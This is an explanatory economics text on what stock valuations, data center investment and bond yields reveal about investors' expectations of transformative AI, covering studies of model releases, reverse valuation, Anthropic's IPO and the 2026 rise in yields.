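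Nvidia's shares fell by 2 percent on the first trading day after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared in September 2026 that OpenAI's new model had reached artificial general intelligence. Roytburg notes that Huang had declared this before, so investors may not have changed p. Shares in companies that depend heavily on OpenAI rose, with the data center company CoreWeave gaining 15 percent. This pattern is consistent with investors changing their minds about which companies would profit, but not about the chance of transformative AI.

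Andrews and Farboodi examined 30 major model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Apart from short periods well before the releases, the S&P 500 and Nvidia's shares moved about as they did around randomly chosen dates. The releases may not have changed p much, R may be close to 1, or the effect may have been too small to detect. If a release raised p by one percentage point and R was 2, the market would rise by only 0.8 percent, and other news in the weeks around a release can easily move it more.

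### Why the date hardly matters

The arrival date enters the formula only through s, which shrinks by 2.3 percent for each year of delay. Delaying arrival from year 10 to year 20 therefore reduces the effect by only a fifth.

| Year of arrival | s | Price change if R = 0 | Price change if R = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.89 | −9 percent | +36 percent |
| 10 | 0.79 | −8 percent | +32 percent |
| 20 | 0.63 | −6 percent | +25 percent |
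| 30 | 0.50 | −5 percent | +20 percent |
| 50 | 0.31 | −3 percent | +12 percent |

Suppose share prices rise by 25 percent and everyone agrees that AI is the reason. Investors might expect a 10 percent chance of AI arriving in year 20 with an R of 5, an 8 percent chance in year 10 with the same R, or a 10 percent chance in year 10 with an R of 4.2. A ten-year difference in timing affects the price as much as a two-point difference in probability, and nobody knows the probability or R nearly that precisely. Share prices are therefore weak evidence of when investors expect AI to arrive.

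Slow adoption doesn't change the result much either. Morningstar reports that economists give a 61 percent chance of moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030 but barely raise their growth forecasts, partly because they expect companies to take time to adopt the technology. If AI arrived in year 10 and its effect on the value of payouts built up evenly over the following ten years, a 10 percent chance with an R of 5 would raise the price by 28 percent instead of 32 percent.

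The prices of single years' payouts would be much more informative than share prices. If AI can arrive only at the end of year 10, a 10 percent chance with an R of 5 raises the value of every later year's payouts by 40 percent and leaves earlier payouts unchanged. The year in which the increase starts would show when investors expect AI to arrive. But no such prices exist beyond about year 10.

### If only some investors look beyond five years

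All of this assumes that every investor takes distant events into account. The evidence from birth rates suggested that many look only four to eight years ahead. Goldman Sachs also notes that US share prices seem to have reflected the benefits of electricity only after productivity had risen.

Suppose investors with a quarter of the market's money look ahead without limit, while the rest ignore anything more than five years away. The price is the average of the two groups' valuations, weighted by their money. With a 10 percent chance of AI in year 10 and an R of 5, the first group values the $100 market at $132 and the second at $100, so the price is $108. An observer who assumed that all investors looked ahead without limit would conclude that they saw only a 2.5 percent chance of AI.

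In year 5, the other investors start to take the possible arrival into account. If its probability is still 10 percent, share prices then rise by about 24 percent relative to the baseline path, even though nothing new has happened. If the possible arrival were in year 20, the same rise would come in year 15. An observer could eventually infer the date from prices, but only five years ahead, and could easily mistake the rise for a reaction to unrelated news.

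Short horizons matter less when the event could happen in any of the next ten years. Short-sighted investors then take half of the 10 percent chance into account immediately and value the market at $119, while the others value it at $135. The resulting price of $123 already includes about two thirds of the full effect, and the rest follows as each later year comes within the short-sighted investors' horizon.

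## What share prices imply about future growth

Valuation usually derives a price from a forecast of payouts, while reverse valuation works back from the price to a forecast that would justify it. In the baseline example, the market costs $100 and will pay $2.50 next year, a yield of 2.5 percent. Investors who require a return of 8 percent a year must therefore expect payouts to grow by 5.5 percent a year for ever.

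### Three unknowns and one price

Few people expect growth to stay the same forever, so analysts often ask how many years of unusually fast growth would justify a price. For a single company, this is roughly how long it can keep competitors from catching up. Mauboussin and Callahan (2026), in *The Neglected Value Driver*, complain that users of cash flow models often lack good grounds for their assumptions about the years after the forecast ends, even though those years often account for most of a company's value.

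Suppose payouts in the baseline market grow by 10 percent a year for N years and by 4 percent a year after that. The price is then

price = PV(D1) + … + PV(DN) + [DN × 1.04/(r − 0.04)] / (1 + r)^N

and one can look for the N that makes it $100. Every combination in the table gives that price.

| Discount rate | Constant growth that justifies $100 | Or: years of 10 percent growth, followed by 4 percent |
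|---|---|---|
| 7 percent | 4.5 percent | 4 |
| 8 percent | 5.5 percent | 11 |
| 9 percent | 6.5 percent | 18 |

Someone who sees only the price can't tell whether investors expect 11 excellent years and require an 8 percent return, or expect 18 and require 9 percent. The number of excellent years needed to justify the price also depends on growth afterward. At a discount rate of 8 percent, five are enough if later growth is 5 percent instead of 4.

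Damodaran instead fixes a forecast of payouts and solves for the discount rate, which gives 8.99 percent for October 2026. That rate includes a premium of 3.70 points over the ten-year Treasury yield, or 3.92 points over a slightly lower estimate of the riskless rate. In *The Price of Risk*, Damodaran calls the method "model-agnostic" because it needs no theory of how investors respond to risk, but it does need the forecast of payouts. For 1 December 2025, Damodaran's page at NYU Stern lists five estimates of the premium, all from the same share prices. The lowest, 3.59 percent, uses normalized earnings and payouts, and the highest, 5.83 percent, uses the average cash yield of the previous ten years. The difference of 2.24 points is almost as large as the gap between the discount rate and growth in the baseline.

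Using the 8.99 percent to infer the growth investors expect would be circular. With a payout yield of 2.5 percent, the constant-growth formula would give growth of about 6.5 percent a year, but that figure comes mostly from the payout forecast used to calculate the 8.99 percent.

A share price can also rise without an increase in expected growth. Damodaran attributes the strength of US shares in 2026 to unexpectedly high earnings and higher forecasts for 2027 and 2028. If payouts start 10 percent higher and investors expect the same growth rates as before, including in the 2040s, the price rises by 10 percent.

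The starting level of profits can also be misleading. Haver Analytics' *Never Have Investors Paid So Much for So Little Corporate Output* (2026) points out that investors are paying high multiples of profits that reflect historically wide margins. If margins fell by a quarter, companies would have to sell a third more to earn the same profit. If margins return to normal, sales would therefore have to grow faster than profits to justify today's prices.

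### What data center spending implies

Wachter and Wachter avoid some of these problems by starting with investment. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle together invested $155 billion in 2022, $150 billion in 2023, $226 billion in 2024 and $381 billion in 2025. Wachter and Wachter expect them to invest $755 billion in 2026 and $1,090 billion, or 3.4 percent of US GDP, in 2027. The 2026 figure comes mostly from the companies' own forecasts. No company has published a forecast for 2027, so Wachter and Wachter estimate that figure from signed contracts, leases and recent growth.

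A company that maximizes profit keeps adding data centers until the last one only just covers its cost. In Wachter and Wachter's model, the amount of capital companies want is proportional to AI productivity, so if they want 2.7 times as much as before, productivity must have risen 2.7-fold. The return that investors require, or discount rate, affects the desired amount before and after the boom in the same proportion, so it cancels out of the ratio. This is an advantage over share prices, because inferring growth from them requires knowing the discount rate.

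To find the increase, they assume that AI equipment loses a quarter of its value each year. The $155 billion spent in 2022 just replaced that loss, so the five companies had AI capital of 155/0.25, or $620 billion. Wachter and Wachter then treat the boom as a single jump in productivity by a factor B before 2024. Over the next four years the companies replace one year's losses on the old capital, expand the total to B times its former size, and replace three years' losses on the larger total:

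investment from 2024 to 2027 = 620 × [0.25 + (B − 1) + 3 × 0.25 × B]

The four years' investment adds up to $2,452 billion, which gives a B of 2.7.

This estimate of B is rough. If the equipment lost only 15 percent of its value a year, B would be 2.2. Estimates for individual companies range from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle. In their slides, Wachter and Wachter also account for most of the spending coming late in the period, which raises B to between 3.4 and 5.0. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* notes that the method also requires assumptions about market power. A company that holds back capacity to keep its prices high would invest less after the same boom, so its spending would understate the rise in productivity.

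But investment shows what managers believe, and Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that the boom does not yet appear in productivity data. They have no investment figures for the years after 2027, so they assume that in both 2028 and 2029 there is a 50 percent chance of another boom of the same size the next year. They did not estimate this probability but chose it because it represents the greatest uncertainty about a yes-or-no event.

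| Further booms by 2030 | Probability | AI productivity, as a multiple of its level before 2024 | AI sector's share of output | Addition to GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None ("moderate") | 25 percent | 2.7 | 8 percent | 5 percent |
| One ("transformative") | 50 percent | 7.2 | 19 percent | 20 percent |
| Two ("singularity") | 25 percent | 19.5 | 39 percent | 58 percent |

A 2.7-fold rise in productivity adds only 5 percent to GDP because the AI sector produced about 3 percent of output beforehand. The average addition across the three rows is 26 percent, and more than half of that comes from the last row. Only the first row is based on investment data, so most of the average depends on the assumed 50 percent.

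### From dividends to a 4 percent chance

Wachter and Wachter use share prices to estimate growth after 2030. Their dividend yield of 1.06 percent means that the S&P 500 cost about 94 times its yearly dividends in May 2026. Their discount rate of 8 percent is the rounded sum of a 5 percent equity risk premium and the 2.7 percent yield on thirty-year inflation-protected government bonds. Together, the dividend yield and the discount rate imply that dividends will grow about 7 percent a year after inflation.

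They assume that AI booms produce all of this growth. A boom raises AI productivity by 169 percent, so a yearly probability p adds an average of p × 169 percent a year:

p × 1.69 = 0.07, so p = 0.041

A 4 percent chance each year amounts to about 34 percent over ten years (1 − 0.96^10). This figure depends heavily on three inputs, so it is not a straightforward market forecast of AI progress.

One is the dividend yield. Buybacks make dividends per share grow faster than total payouts, and a boom has to account for only the growth in total payouts. With a payout yield of 2.5 percent and the same discount rate, total payouts grow 5.5 percent a year, and p falls to 3.3 percent.

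Crediting all growth to AI is harder to defend, because dividends per share have grown about 2.6 percent a year after inflation since 1979, mostly without AI. If ordinary growth continues at that rate, booms have to account for only 2.9 percentage points, and p is 1.7 percent.

The 5 percent risk premium is also an assumption. Damodaran's 8.99 percent includes inflation, so if investors expect 2.5 percent inflation, they require a return of about 6.5 percent after inflation. That would leave only 1.4 points of growth to attribute to AI.

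| Assumptions | Growth after inflation that AI must explain | Chance of a boom each year | Chance of at least one boom in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and Wachter's | 7.0 percent | 4.1 percent | 34 percent |
| Total payouts instead of dividends | 5.5 percent | 3.3 percent | 28 percent |
| Total payouts, with ordinary growth of 2.6 percent | 2.9 percent | 1.7 percent | 16 percent |
| The same, with Damodaran's discount rate | 1.4 percent | 0.8 percent | 8 percent |

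Other corrections would raise the probability. The calculation treats the whole S&P 500 as the AI sector, but the index also contains banks, drug makers and supermarkets. If AI provided a third of all payouts, a boom would raise total payouts by only 56 percent. Explaining growth of 7 percent a year would then require a 12 percent chance of a boom each year, and the last row of the table would rise from 0.8 to 2.5 percent. These figures apply only at the start, because AI's portion of total payouts grows with every boom.

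The required return on AI companies may also be higher than on the index. Wachter and Wachter use a required return of 15 percent after inflation to value AI investment, rather than 8. At 15 percent, their model implies that AI companies should cost about 14 times their yearly earnings, compared with 34 times at 10 percent. Each point added to the required return used for the index would raise p by 0.6 points.

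### A boom is not transformative AI

Even if the 34 percent figure were right, it would not be the probability of transformative AI. In the moderate scenario, the AI sector produces 8 percent of output in 2030, and one further boom would then bring a one-time increase in GDP of about 14 percent. That would be very valuable, but spread over a decade it would add little more than one percentage point a year to growth.

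Two booms in quick succession would raise GDP by about 50 percent, and three would multiply it by 2.5. With a 4 percent chance of a boom each year and at most one boom a year, the probability of two or more within ten years is 6 percent, and the probability of three or more is 0.6 percent. The probability that best matches the definition of transformative AI is therefore much lower than 34 percent, even under the assumptions that give the table's highest figure.

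Wachter and Wachter simulated 10,000 possible paths for the economy up to 2050. When the paths start from the moderate scenario, AI adds an average of 30 percent to GDP by 2050, and no boom occurs after 2030 in 44 percent of them. The economy's average growth approaches 7 percent a year only in the very long run, when AI produces nearly all output.

Wachter and Wachter's name for their middle scenario, "transformative", can cause confusion, because the scenario adds 20 percent to GDP by 2030, or less than three points a year. Their "singularity" scenario, which adds 58 percent, is closer to what "transformative" usually means, but its 25 percent probability comes from the coin tosses they assume, not from share prices.

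### Anthropic at $1.5 trillion

The share price of a single AI company should be easier to interpret than an index, because fewer unrelated businesses affect it. The AI developer Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026. In *The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives*, Damodaran (2026) sets out to value the company along what he considers its most likely path, and invites readers to choose a different one. A week earlier, he had argued that investors would price Anthropic on measures such as its annualized revenue instead of valuing it this way. According to Oreskovic (2026), in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, the company sold its shares in November at $83 each, above its announced range, giving it a value of $1.5 trillion.

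Damodaran has also suggested working backwards from the prices of AI companies to the revenue they would need. A simple version, with illustrative inputs, starts from a $1.5 trillion valuation of Anthropic. Suppose investors require a return of 10 percent a year and the company spends all its cash on growth for ten years. It must then be worth $3.9 trillion in year ten. If it is valued at 25 times its yearly profit at that point, that profit has to be $156 billion. With a profit margin of 30 percent, revenue has to be about $520 billion a year.

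In this example, all of Anthropic's value comes from payments after year ten. If it also had to sell new shares to pay for computing power, those payments would account for more than 100 percent of its value, as they did for Amazon in 1999. But revenue in 2028 and 2030 will show whether the company is on its way to $520 billion, so the share price can respond strongly to near-term results even though the payments are distant.

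Phalippou (2026), in *Anthropic at $1.4 Trillion?*, doubts that such exercises are worth doing. He suggests that when one analyst arrives at $1 trillion and another at $1.5 trillion, it is probably because the first assumes perpetual growth of 3 percent and the second 3.5 percent, but this can't be the main reason. Even if the whole value came from the years of perpetual growth, the extra half point would raise it by half only at a discount rate of 4.5 percent, which is less than a ten-year Treasury bond yielded in October. At a discount rate of 10 percent, it would raise the value by about 8 percent. The analysts must disagree mainly about how large and profitable the company will be when perpetual growth begins.

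Phalippou is right on the broader point that the inputs matter far more than the mathematics. If the profit margin were 20 percent instead of 30, Anthropic would need revenue of $780 billion. If investors in year ten paid only 15 times its profit, it would need $860 billion even with a 30 percent margin.

None of these amounts requires transformative AI. Revenue of $520 billion is less than 2 percent of US GDP in 2026, and Anthropic sells to customers around the world. An investor could pay $83 a share because they expect Anthropic to be an extremely successful software company in an economy that grows at its usual rate. Another could pay the same price because they expect much faster economic growth but give Anthropic only a modest chance of surviving its competitors.

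### When high prices build the capital

Reverse valuation can at best reveal what investors believe, and they may be wrong. In Caballero's model, investors are wrong for a while, and their mistake changes the economy.

Investors in the model overestimate the return on capital by an amount x, which shrinks as they see actual results. Suppose that in the baseline market payouts will grow by 4.5 percent a year, investors require a return of 8 percent, and x is 1 point, which they expect to last. They then accept a payout yield of 2.5 percent (8 − 1 − 4.5) and pay $100. An analyst who infers growth from this price and the 8 percent required return would conclude that investors expect payouts to grow by 5.5 percent a year. Once x has disappeared, the market is worth $71.

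Before that happens, the high price leads companies to add data centers and other equipment faster than the old ones wear out. In the model, investment depends on the price of existing capital relative to the cost of new capital.

The additional capital can outlast the mistake because AI shifts income to capital owners, whose extra savings lower the interest rate. Capital can then earn less and still be worth keeping. The economy can therefore settle in either of two stable conditions, one with little capital and one with a lot. If it starts with little, correct prices keep it there. A period of excessive prices can move it to the high-capital condition, but if investors discover their mistake too early, the boom collapses and the economy returns to where it began.

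Share prices fall in both cases. Capital's value relative to its replacement cost is the same in both stable conditions, so a high price can only be temporary. The people who paid for the boom bear the loss, while workers end up with higher wages if the capital remains. AI shares could therefore be overpriced and later crash even if the technology succeeds and output rises for good.

How well this describes AI depends partly on how long the equipment lasts. If it loses a quarter of its value each year, as Wachter and Wachter assume, only 32 percent is left after four years. Railroads are a much better example of capital that stays in place. The US network grew from 9,000 miles of track in 1850 to a peak of 254,000 in 1916, and companies abandoned much of it only decades later, when cars and highways competed with it. Data centers full of chips would survive a fall in share prices only if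 their owners kept buying new chips. In Caballero's model, lower interest rates give owners a reason to keep buying, but the model doesn't estimate how much of today's share prices is due to x.

The model also weakens the case for treating investment and share prices as separate evidence. If companies build because their shares are expensive, the 2.7-fold boom that Wachter and Wachter infer from spending and the 4 percent chance they infer from prices could both result from the same mistaken belief. They accept that managers as a group can be too optimistic, as happened with fiber-optic cables in the late 1990s. The five companies may also be counting on winning the same customers. Wachter and Wachter's slides therefore describe the inferred boom as an upper limit on the true productivity gain, as far as overoptimism is concerned.

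Profits should eventually reveal such a mistake, since x shrinks only when returns are lower than expected. So far, earnings in 2026 have been higher than expected. But some of those earnings come from selling chips and equipment to companies building data centers, and would fall if lower share prices led those companies to build less.

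## What bond prices say about transformative AI

Government bonds promise fixed payments, so their prices are easier to interpret than share prices. If the price of an inflation-protected bond changes, investors have most likely changed how much they value money on the date it pays. Several economists have therefore looked in bond prices for signs that investors expect transformative AI.

### A payment that AI can't change

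Suppose an inflation-protected bond makes a single payment in thirty years, worth $100 in today's money. At a real interest rate of 2.7 percent, it costs $45. Because the payment is fixed, k is 1 and the revaluation factor R is c^(−γ). This is the value of a dollar to investors after AI arrives, relative to its value without AI. The table shows how a 10 percent chance that AI arrives before the bond matures would change its price and yield if γ is 2.

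| If AI arrives | Value of a dollar | Bond price | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction, or such abundance that money is worthless | $0 | −10 percent | +0.36 points |
| Investors consume 2.3 times as much | $0.19 | −8 percent | +0.29 points |
| Investors consume 15 percent more | $0.76 | −2 percent | +0.08 points |
| Investors consume 25 percent less | $1.78 | +8 percent | −0.26 points |

Bond yields rise if investors expect AI to cause either extinction or a widely shared boom, whereas share prices can rise on the prospect of a boom but fall on the prospect of extinction. This makes bonds a clearer test of whether investors expect transformative AI, but not a very sensitive one. A 10 percent chance of transformative AI can lower the price of a thirty-year bond by at most 10 percent, however fast the economy would grow afterwards, so it adds at most about a third of a percentage point to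 the yield.

The same 10 percent fall in price raises a ten-year bond's yield by as much as 1.1 percentage points, because the loss is spread over fewer years. But if transformative AI arrives in year nine, a boom has little time to make people rich before the bond matures.

### The argument from low interest rates

In January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that long-term real interest rates were too low for investors to expect transformative AI soon. The yield on thirty-year inflation-protected US bonds was 1.6 percent at the end of 2022, up from below zero that March. Britain sold a fifty-year inflation-protected bond at a yield of −2.4 percent in the autumn of 2021.

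The paper calculates what yields should have been by putting forecasts of AI timelines into the standard interest rate equation, with γ equal to 1 and impatience of 1 percent. In this calculation, the economy grows by 1.8 percent a year until transformative AI arrives. At that point there is a 15 percent chance that humanity dies out and an 85 percent chance that growth jumps to 30 percent a year.

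| Assumed chance of transformative AI | Rise in the thirty-year real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 10 percent by 2043 | 0.5 points |
| 20 percent by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45 percent by 2043 | 3 points |
| 50 percent by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50 percent by 2027 | 13 points |

The first row is higher than the 0.36-point maximum given above because AI can also arrive between 2043 and the bond's maturity. With the 45 percent forecast, raising the chance of extinction from zero to 100 percent raises the predicted rate only from 5.8 to 6.3 percent, because even without extinction, extra money would be worth almost nothing to people after decades of 30 percent growth.

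Chow and colleagues conclude that investors gave very little weight to transformative AI within ten years, and that market prices conflict with the 45 percent forecast and any earlier one. The evidence against the forecasts in the last two rows is strong, since real rates in their data had never exceeded 5 percent. The evidence against the first two is much weaker, because even with no prospect of AI, the model predicts a real rate of 2.8 percent, 1.2 points above the actual rate. That error is larger than the effect of a 20 percent chance of transformative AI by 2043. Chow and colleagues reply that a missing factor such as precautionary saving would lower the model's rate with or without AI, so the difference between the two rates is still informative. But detecting that difference in a single observed yield requires knowing what the yield would have been without AI.

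They also consider that bond investors might have been wrong. A rise of 3 percentage points in interest rates would cost holders of US government bonds about $2 trillion, and they attribute at least $1 trillion of that to bonds with more than ten years to run. Someone confident that transformative AI is near could profit by selling such bonds short, or borrow cheaply and spend the money now. Short selling makes money only if other investors change their minds before any catastrophe, while the benefit of borrowing to spend now doesn't depend on that.

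By the spring of 2026 the thirty-year real yield had risen 1.1 points to 2.7 percent, so a bet against these bonds would have made money. The rise matches the model's prediction for a 20 percent chance of transformative AI by 2043, but other causes, such as government borrowing and monetary policy, would have to be ruled out before attributing it to expectations about AI.

Some critics doubt that people who fear extinction would borrow and spend, since it makes more sense to plan for the futures in which they survive. But the equation already assumes this kind of planning, since the lender asks only for enough interest to make up for the chance of never using the money. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth takes different forms. Growth that consisted mainly of new products, for example, might raise interest rates less.

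### Growth and interest rates across countries

The test works only if higher expected growth raises interest rates. Chow and colleagues first compared yields on inflation-protected bonds in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada with economic growth over the following ten to twenty years. Higher yields tended to precede faster growth. Taken literally, this relationship meant that the American ten-year yield of 1.6 percent at the end of 2022 implied growth of 2.6 percent a year. Chow and colleagues warn that the observations overlap in time and that the four economies tend to grow together, so there is much less independent evidence than the number of points on the graph suggests.

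The November 2023 paper by Chow and colleagues compares up to 89 countries, using inflation forecasts to estimate real interest rates where no inflation-protected bonds exist. It also uses unexpected news about valuable patents to identify changes in growth expectations that interest rates did not cause. Both approaches confirm a positive relationship between expected growth and real interest rates. Expected growth was nowhere near 30 percent in any of these countries, so applying the relationship to transformative AI means extrapolating far beyond the data.

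Chow and colleagues revised the paper again in June 2026 and changed its title to refer to real interest rates instead of asset pricing. Andrews and Farboodi report that the new version finds a positive relation between medium-term real rates and both expected and actual growth. Most earlier studies found a weak or negative relation, but they used shorter-term rates or other measures of inflation. The new version also discusses how AI could lower rates by making investors less certain of their future consumption. Its appendix lists models in which expectations of an AI boom leave yields flat or reduce them. High real rates would still be some evidence that investors expect a boom, but low rates are weaker evidence that they don't.

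### Thirty model releases

The level of interest rates depends on many things besides AI, so in the July 2026 version of their paper, Andrews and Farboodi study how yields changed around 30 dates from 2022 to 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. They used the same dates to study share prices.

They track yields from 30 trading days before each release date to 30 trading days after. Many of these periods overlap, especially in 2025, when 16 of the 30 dates fell, so they use a regression that lets one trading day count towards several releases. The regression estimates the typical change in yields on each day relative to a release, and adding up these estimates gives the total change.

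Long-term yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and they were still lower six weeks after the release. Most of the fall came before the release, starting about 10 to 15 trading days ahead of it. Andrews and Farboodi point out that outside experts had early access to some models, so information could have leaked. That is possible, but a fall that starts so early could more easily be a coincidence than a sudden move on the day of the release.

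They then use Metaculus forecasts to judge whether each release was good or bad news about the speed of progress. The median forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier around the time of 17 releases and later around the time of the other 13. The fall in yields was concentrated in the first group.

With only 30 dates, a few unrelated events could produce such a pattern. One test replaces the release dates with random dates from the same years, 5,000 times, and counts how often the result is as extreme. That test would be misleading if laboratories time their releases in response to one another, so a second keeps the real dates and shifts the record of yields by up to 199 trading days in either direction. A third ranks the releases by how far the forecast moved and by how far yields moved, and checks whether the two rankings agree. The table gives p-values, corrected for testing many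 bonds at once. A p-value is the probability of a result this extreme if releases and yields were unrelated.

| Releases | Test | 15 days either side | 30 days either side |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | Random dates | 0.039 | 0.132 |
| All 30 | Shifted yields | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| Forecast moved earlier (17) | Random dates | 0.007 | 0.040 |
| Forecast moved earlier (17) | Shifted yields | 0.030 | 0.120 |
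| Forecast moved later (13) | Random dates | 0.976 | 0.744 |
| Forecast moved later (13) | Shifted yields | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| All 30 | Agreement of rankings | 0.003 | 0.441 |

The evidence is good for the shorter period and mostly weak for the longer one, in which more unrelated news reaches the market. For example, Silicon Valley Bank collapsed four days before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Leaving out any one release changes the results little. Leaving out any two or three never reverses the fall for the group of 17, although some combinations make it statistically insignificant. The fall at long maturities also remains after controlling for economic surprises, stock market volatility and the tone of the news.

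### What a fall in yields could mean

In the standard model, lower yields mean that investors expect slower growth, are less certain about the future or see a smaller chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance. Andrews and Farboodi find that uncertainty explains very little of the fall in yields. With γ equal to 2, the fall would mean that the average release lowered either expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 percentage points.

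Around the releases, long-term ordinary government bonds gained more than inflation-protected ones. A lower chance of an extreme outcome would raise both prices by the same percentage, because money from either kind of bond would be worthless after such an outcome. A change in that chance therefore can't be the whole explanation, and the larger gain in ordinary bonds suggests that investors also lowered their forecasts of inflation.

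Over 30 releases, the cuts in expected growth add up to 1.47 percentage points, which would leave only about 0.5 points of a normal growth rate of about 2 percent. The cuts in the yearly chance of an extreme outcome add up to 2.93 percentage points, so investors would have had to start with at least a 26 percent chance of extinction or unlimited abundance within ten years. Andrews and Farboodi call the model's assumptions implausible. It is also strange for release after release to surprise investors in the same direction, because if yields fell predictably around releases, traders would buy bonds earlier and the pattern would disappear.

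In both Maresca's 2026 model and Caballero's, bond yields can fall while investors become more optimistic about the economy. The abstract of Maresca's paper, as posted on Marginal Revolution, describes the effect on yields as negative but muted at every maturity.

Another possibility is that government bonds became safer. According to The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, faster growth raises tax revenue a lot and government spending only a little, so holders of government debt gain from higher productivity. The bond manager PIMCO thinks this effect and precautionary saving could lower interest rates over the medium term, even if AI raises growth in the long run. But Andrews and Farboodi find no clear change in the price of insurance against a US default, which should have fallen if releases had made a default less likely.

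None of these explanations accounts for why yields hardly moved around the 13 releases after which forecasters expected general AI later. If good news lowers yields, bad news should raise them. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that these releases were not really bad news, because the Metaculus probability of human-level AI before 2040 still rose around them, by 0.5 points on average, compared with 1.3 points around the other 17.

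### Open and closed models

Most leading laboratories keep their flagship models closed, meaning customers can use but not download them. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, repeated an earlier version of the analysis with 24 closed models and 23 open ones, which anyone can download and modify. The open models came mostly from Meta, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

Thirty-year yields fell by 0.13 to 0.18 points around closed releases and rose by 0.11 to 0.15 points around open ones. Across all 47 releases, the change was too small to distinguish from zero. Yields on inflation-protected bonds followed the same pattern but moved a little more than half as much.

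Open models tend to be less capable, and many are Chinese, but neither fact explains the difference. Björkegren found no consistent difference in yields between strong and weak models, or between Chinese and other open models. Investors may think open models spread the gains more widely or lead more companies to borrow and invest. The rise around open releases is less certain than the fall around closed ones, and in some tests it is hard to distinguish from the general trend. Andrews and Farboodi also report similar results when they add Meta and DeepSeek to their list.

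If Björkegren is right, AI progress can push bond yields up or down, and adding up the falls in yields around closed model releases greatly exaggerates AI's total effect on them.

### A higher long-run rate with no clear cause

Yields fell around major releases while interest rates generally were rising. Christensen and Rudebusch study the long-run real interest rate, the short-term rate that investors expect once temporary disturbances have passed. They take four estimates of it from bond prices, using models designed to remove the extra return investors demand for holding long-term bonds. The four estimates rose by an average of 1.16 percentage points from their lows in 2020 or 2021 to September 2025.

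Christensen and Rudebusch then add up the changes in three-day windows around different kinds of news. They use short windows because unrelated news can easily affect the one- to three-month periods in Andrews and Farboodi's study, and because investors with money at stake have good reason to respond quickly.

| Days counted | Average change in the long-run real rate, from its low to September 2025 |
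|---|---|
| All days | +1.16 points |
| Around 52 pieces of news about government budgets | +0.23 points |
| Around 26 AI release dates | −0.28 points |
| Around Federal Reserve meetings | −0.23 points |

The fall around AI news is statistically significant in three of the four estimates, but only at the 5 or 10 percent level. The yield on ten-year inflation-protected bonds fell far more over the same windows, by almost a full percentage point in total. Most of the fall in that yield must therefore come from nearer-term interest rates or the extra return on long-term bonds, rather than from a lower long-run rate.

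These results and the timing of the rise up to 2025 make AI an unlikely cause. The estimates rose mainly from 2021 to 2023, and the study's first AI date is the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. But the AI windows cover only 75 of 1,431 trading days. Investors also learn about AI from earnings reports, construction plans and their own use of it, and the study can't measure how much those sources raised or lowered rates.

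### The rise in yields in 2026

The ten-year government bond yield rose from 4.18 percent in January 2026 to 5.29 percent at the end of September. It then reached 5.34 percent, its highest since 2002, and the thirty-year yield reached 5.69 percent, according to The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026). Croucher put government bond yields near 5 percent in the week to 20 November, when AI shares fell sharply.

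According to The News International, strategists at the Dutch bank ING attribute about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields to AI and most of the rest to inflation and government deficits. They attribute about 70 percent of AI's contribution to expectations of higher productivity and 25 percent to borrowing by companies that invest in AI. If these fractions apply to the whole rise of 1.11 percentage points between January and September, AI added about 0.22 points, including about 0.16 from expected productivity and 0.06 from borrowing.

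Even if ING is right, 0.16 points is little evidence of transformative AI. With γ equal to 1, the real rate would rise by that much if investors were certain that growth would be 0.16 points higher. In the model that Chow and colleagues used in 2023, a 2 percent chance of transformative AI within ten years would raise the ten-year real rate by about the same amount. The yield alone doesn't show whether investors expect a small, certain gain or a small chance of an enormous one. ING also notes that the ten-year real yield was about 2.9 percent in October, below the 4 percent it reached during the dot-com boom, when investors had much more modest hopes for technology.

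Jacob Manoukian of JPMorgan Private Bank puts more emphasis on productivity but doesn't estimate the size of its effect. *Bond market may be pricing AI productivity gains as yields rise* (Yasmin, 2026) quotes him as saying that the bond market "might be sniffing out" a better productivity cycle, and he thinks other investors neglect this interpretation. He also points to the supply of new debt. AI-related borrowing had passed $220 billion by late August, double the total for all of 2025, and he thought it could equal half of the US government's issuance of longer-term bonds by the end of the year.

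In a February 2026 poll by the University of Chicago's Clark Center, which Robeco's *Divergent* reports, nearly 60 percent of economists said AI's impact on the long-run real interest rate would be negligible. A month later, in an interview for the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations had not shown up in interest rates.

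### Expected growth or heavy borrowing

In *Is the AI Buildout Pushing Up Yields?*, the economist Robin Brooks (2026) blames the government for rising yields. He compares how much different parts of the US economy save and invest. During the technology boom around 2000, companies outside finance went from saving more than they invested to borrowing, and for a few years they borrowed as much as the whole country borrowed from abroad. In early 2026 these companies were still saving more than they invested, while the government was borrowing heavily.

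Brooks's figures are a better measure of the pressure on interest rates than the number of bonds that AI companies sell. A company that pays for a data center with its own cash also reduces the supply of savings, because it would otherwise have lent that cash or paid it to shareholders. Brooks's figures include this effect, which bond sales miss. But his data end in March, before most of the year's AI spending and borrowing. They also combine AI companies with all others, so the savings of the rest can hide heavy borrowing by a few.

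Brooks's evidence is mainly about borrowing, but higher expected growth can raise yields even if companies borrow nothing. The deficit was already large, so its size alone doesn't explain why yields rose so much in 2026. It could explain the rise only if investors learned that it would be larger or last longer than they had expected. Up to September 2025, budget news explained only about a fifth of the rise in the long-run real rate.

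Yields were still near 5 percent in November, when AI shares fell. This is evidence against a large AI effect on yields only if investors sold AI shares because they had become less hopeful about growth. In that case, if hopes for AI had pushed yields up, yields should have fallen too. But if investors sold mainly because of the cost of financing AI, as Croucher thinks, high yields were a cause of the fall in share prices.

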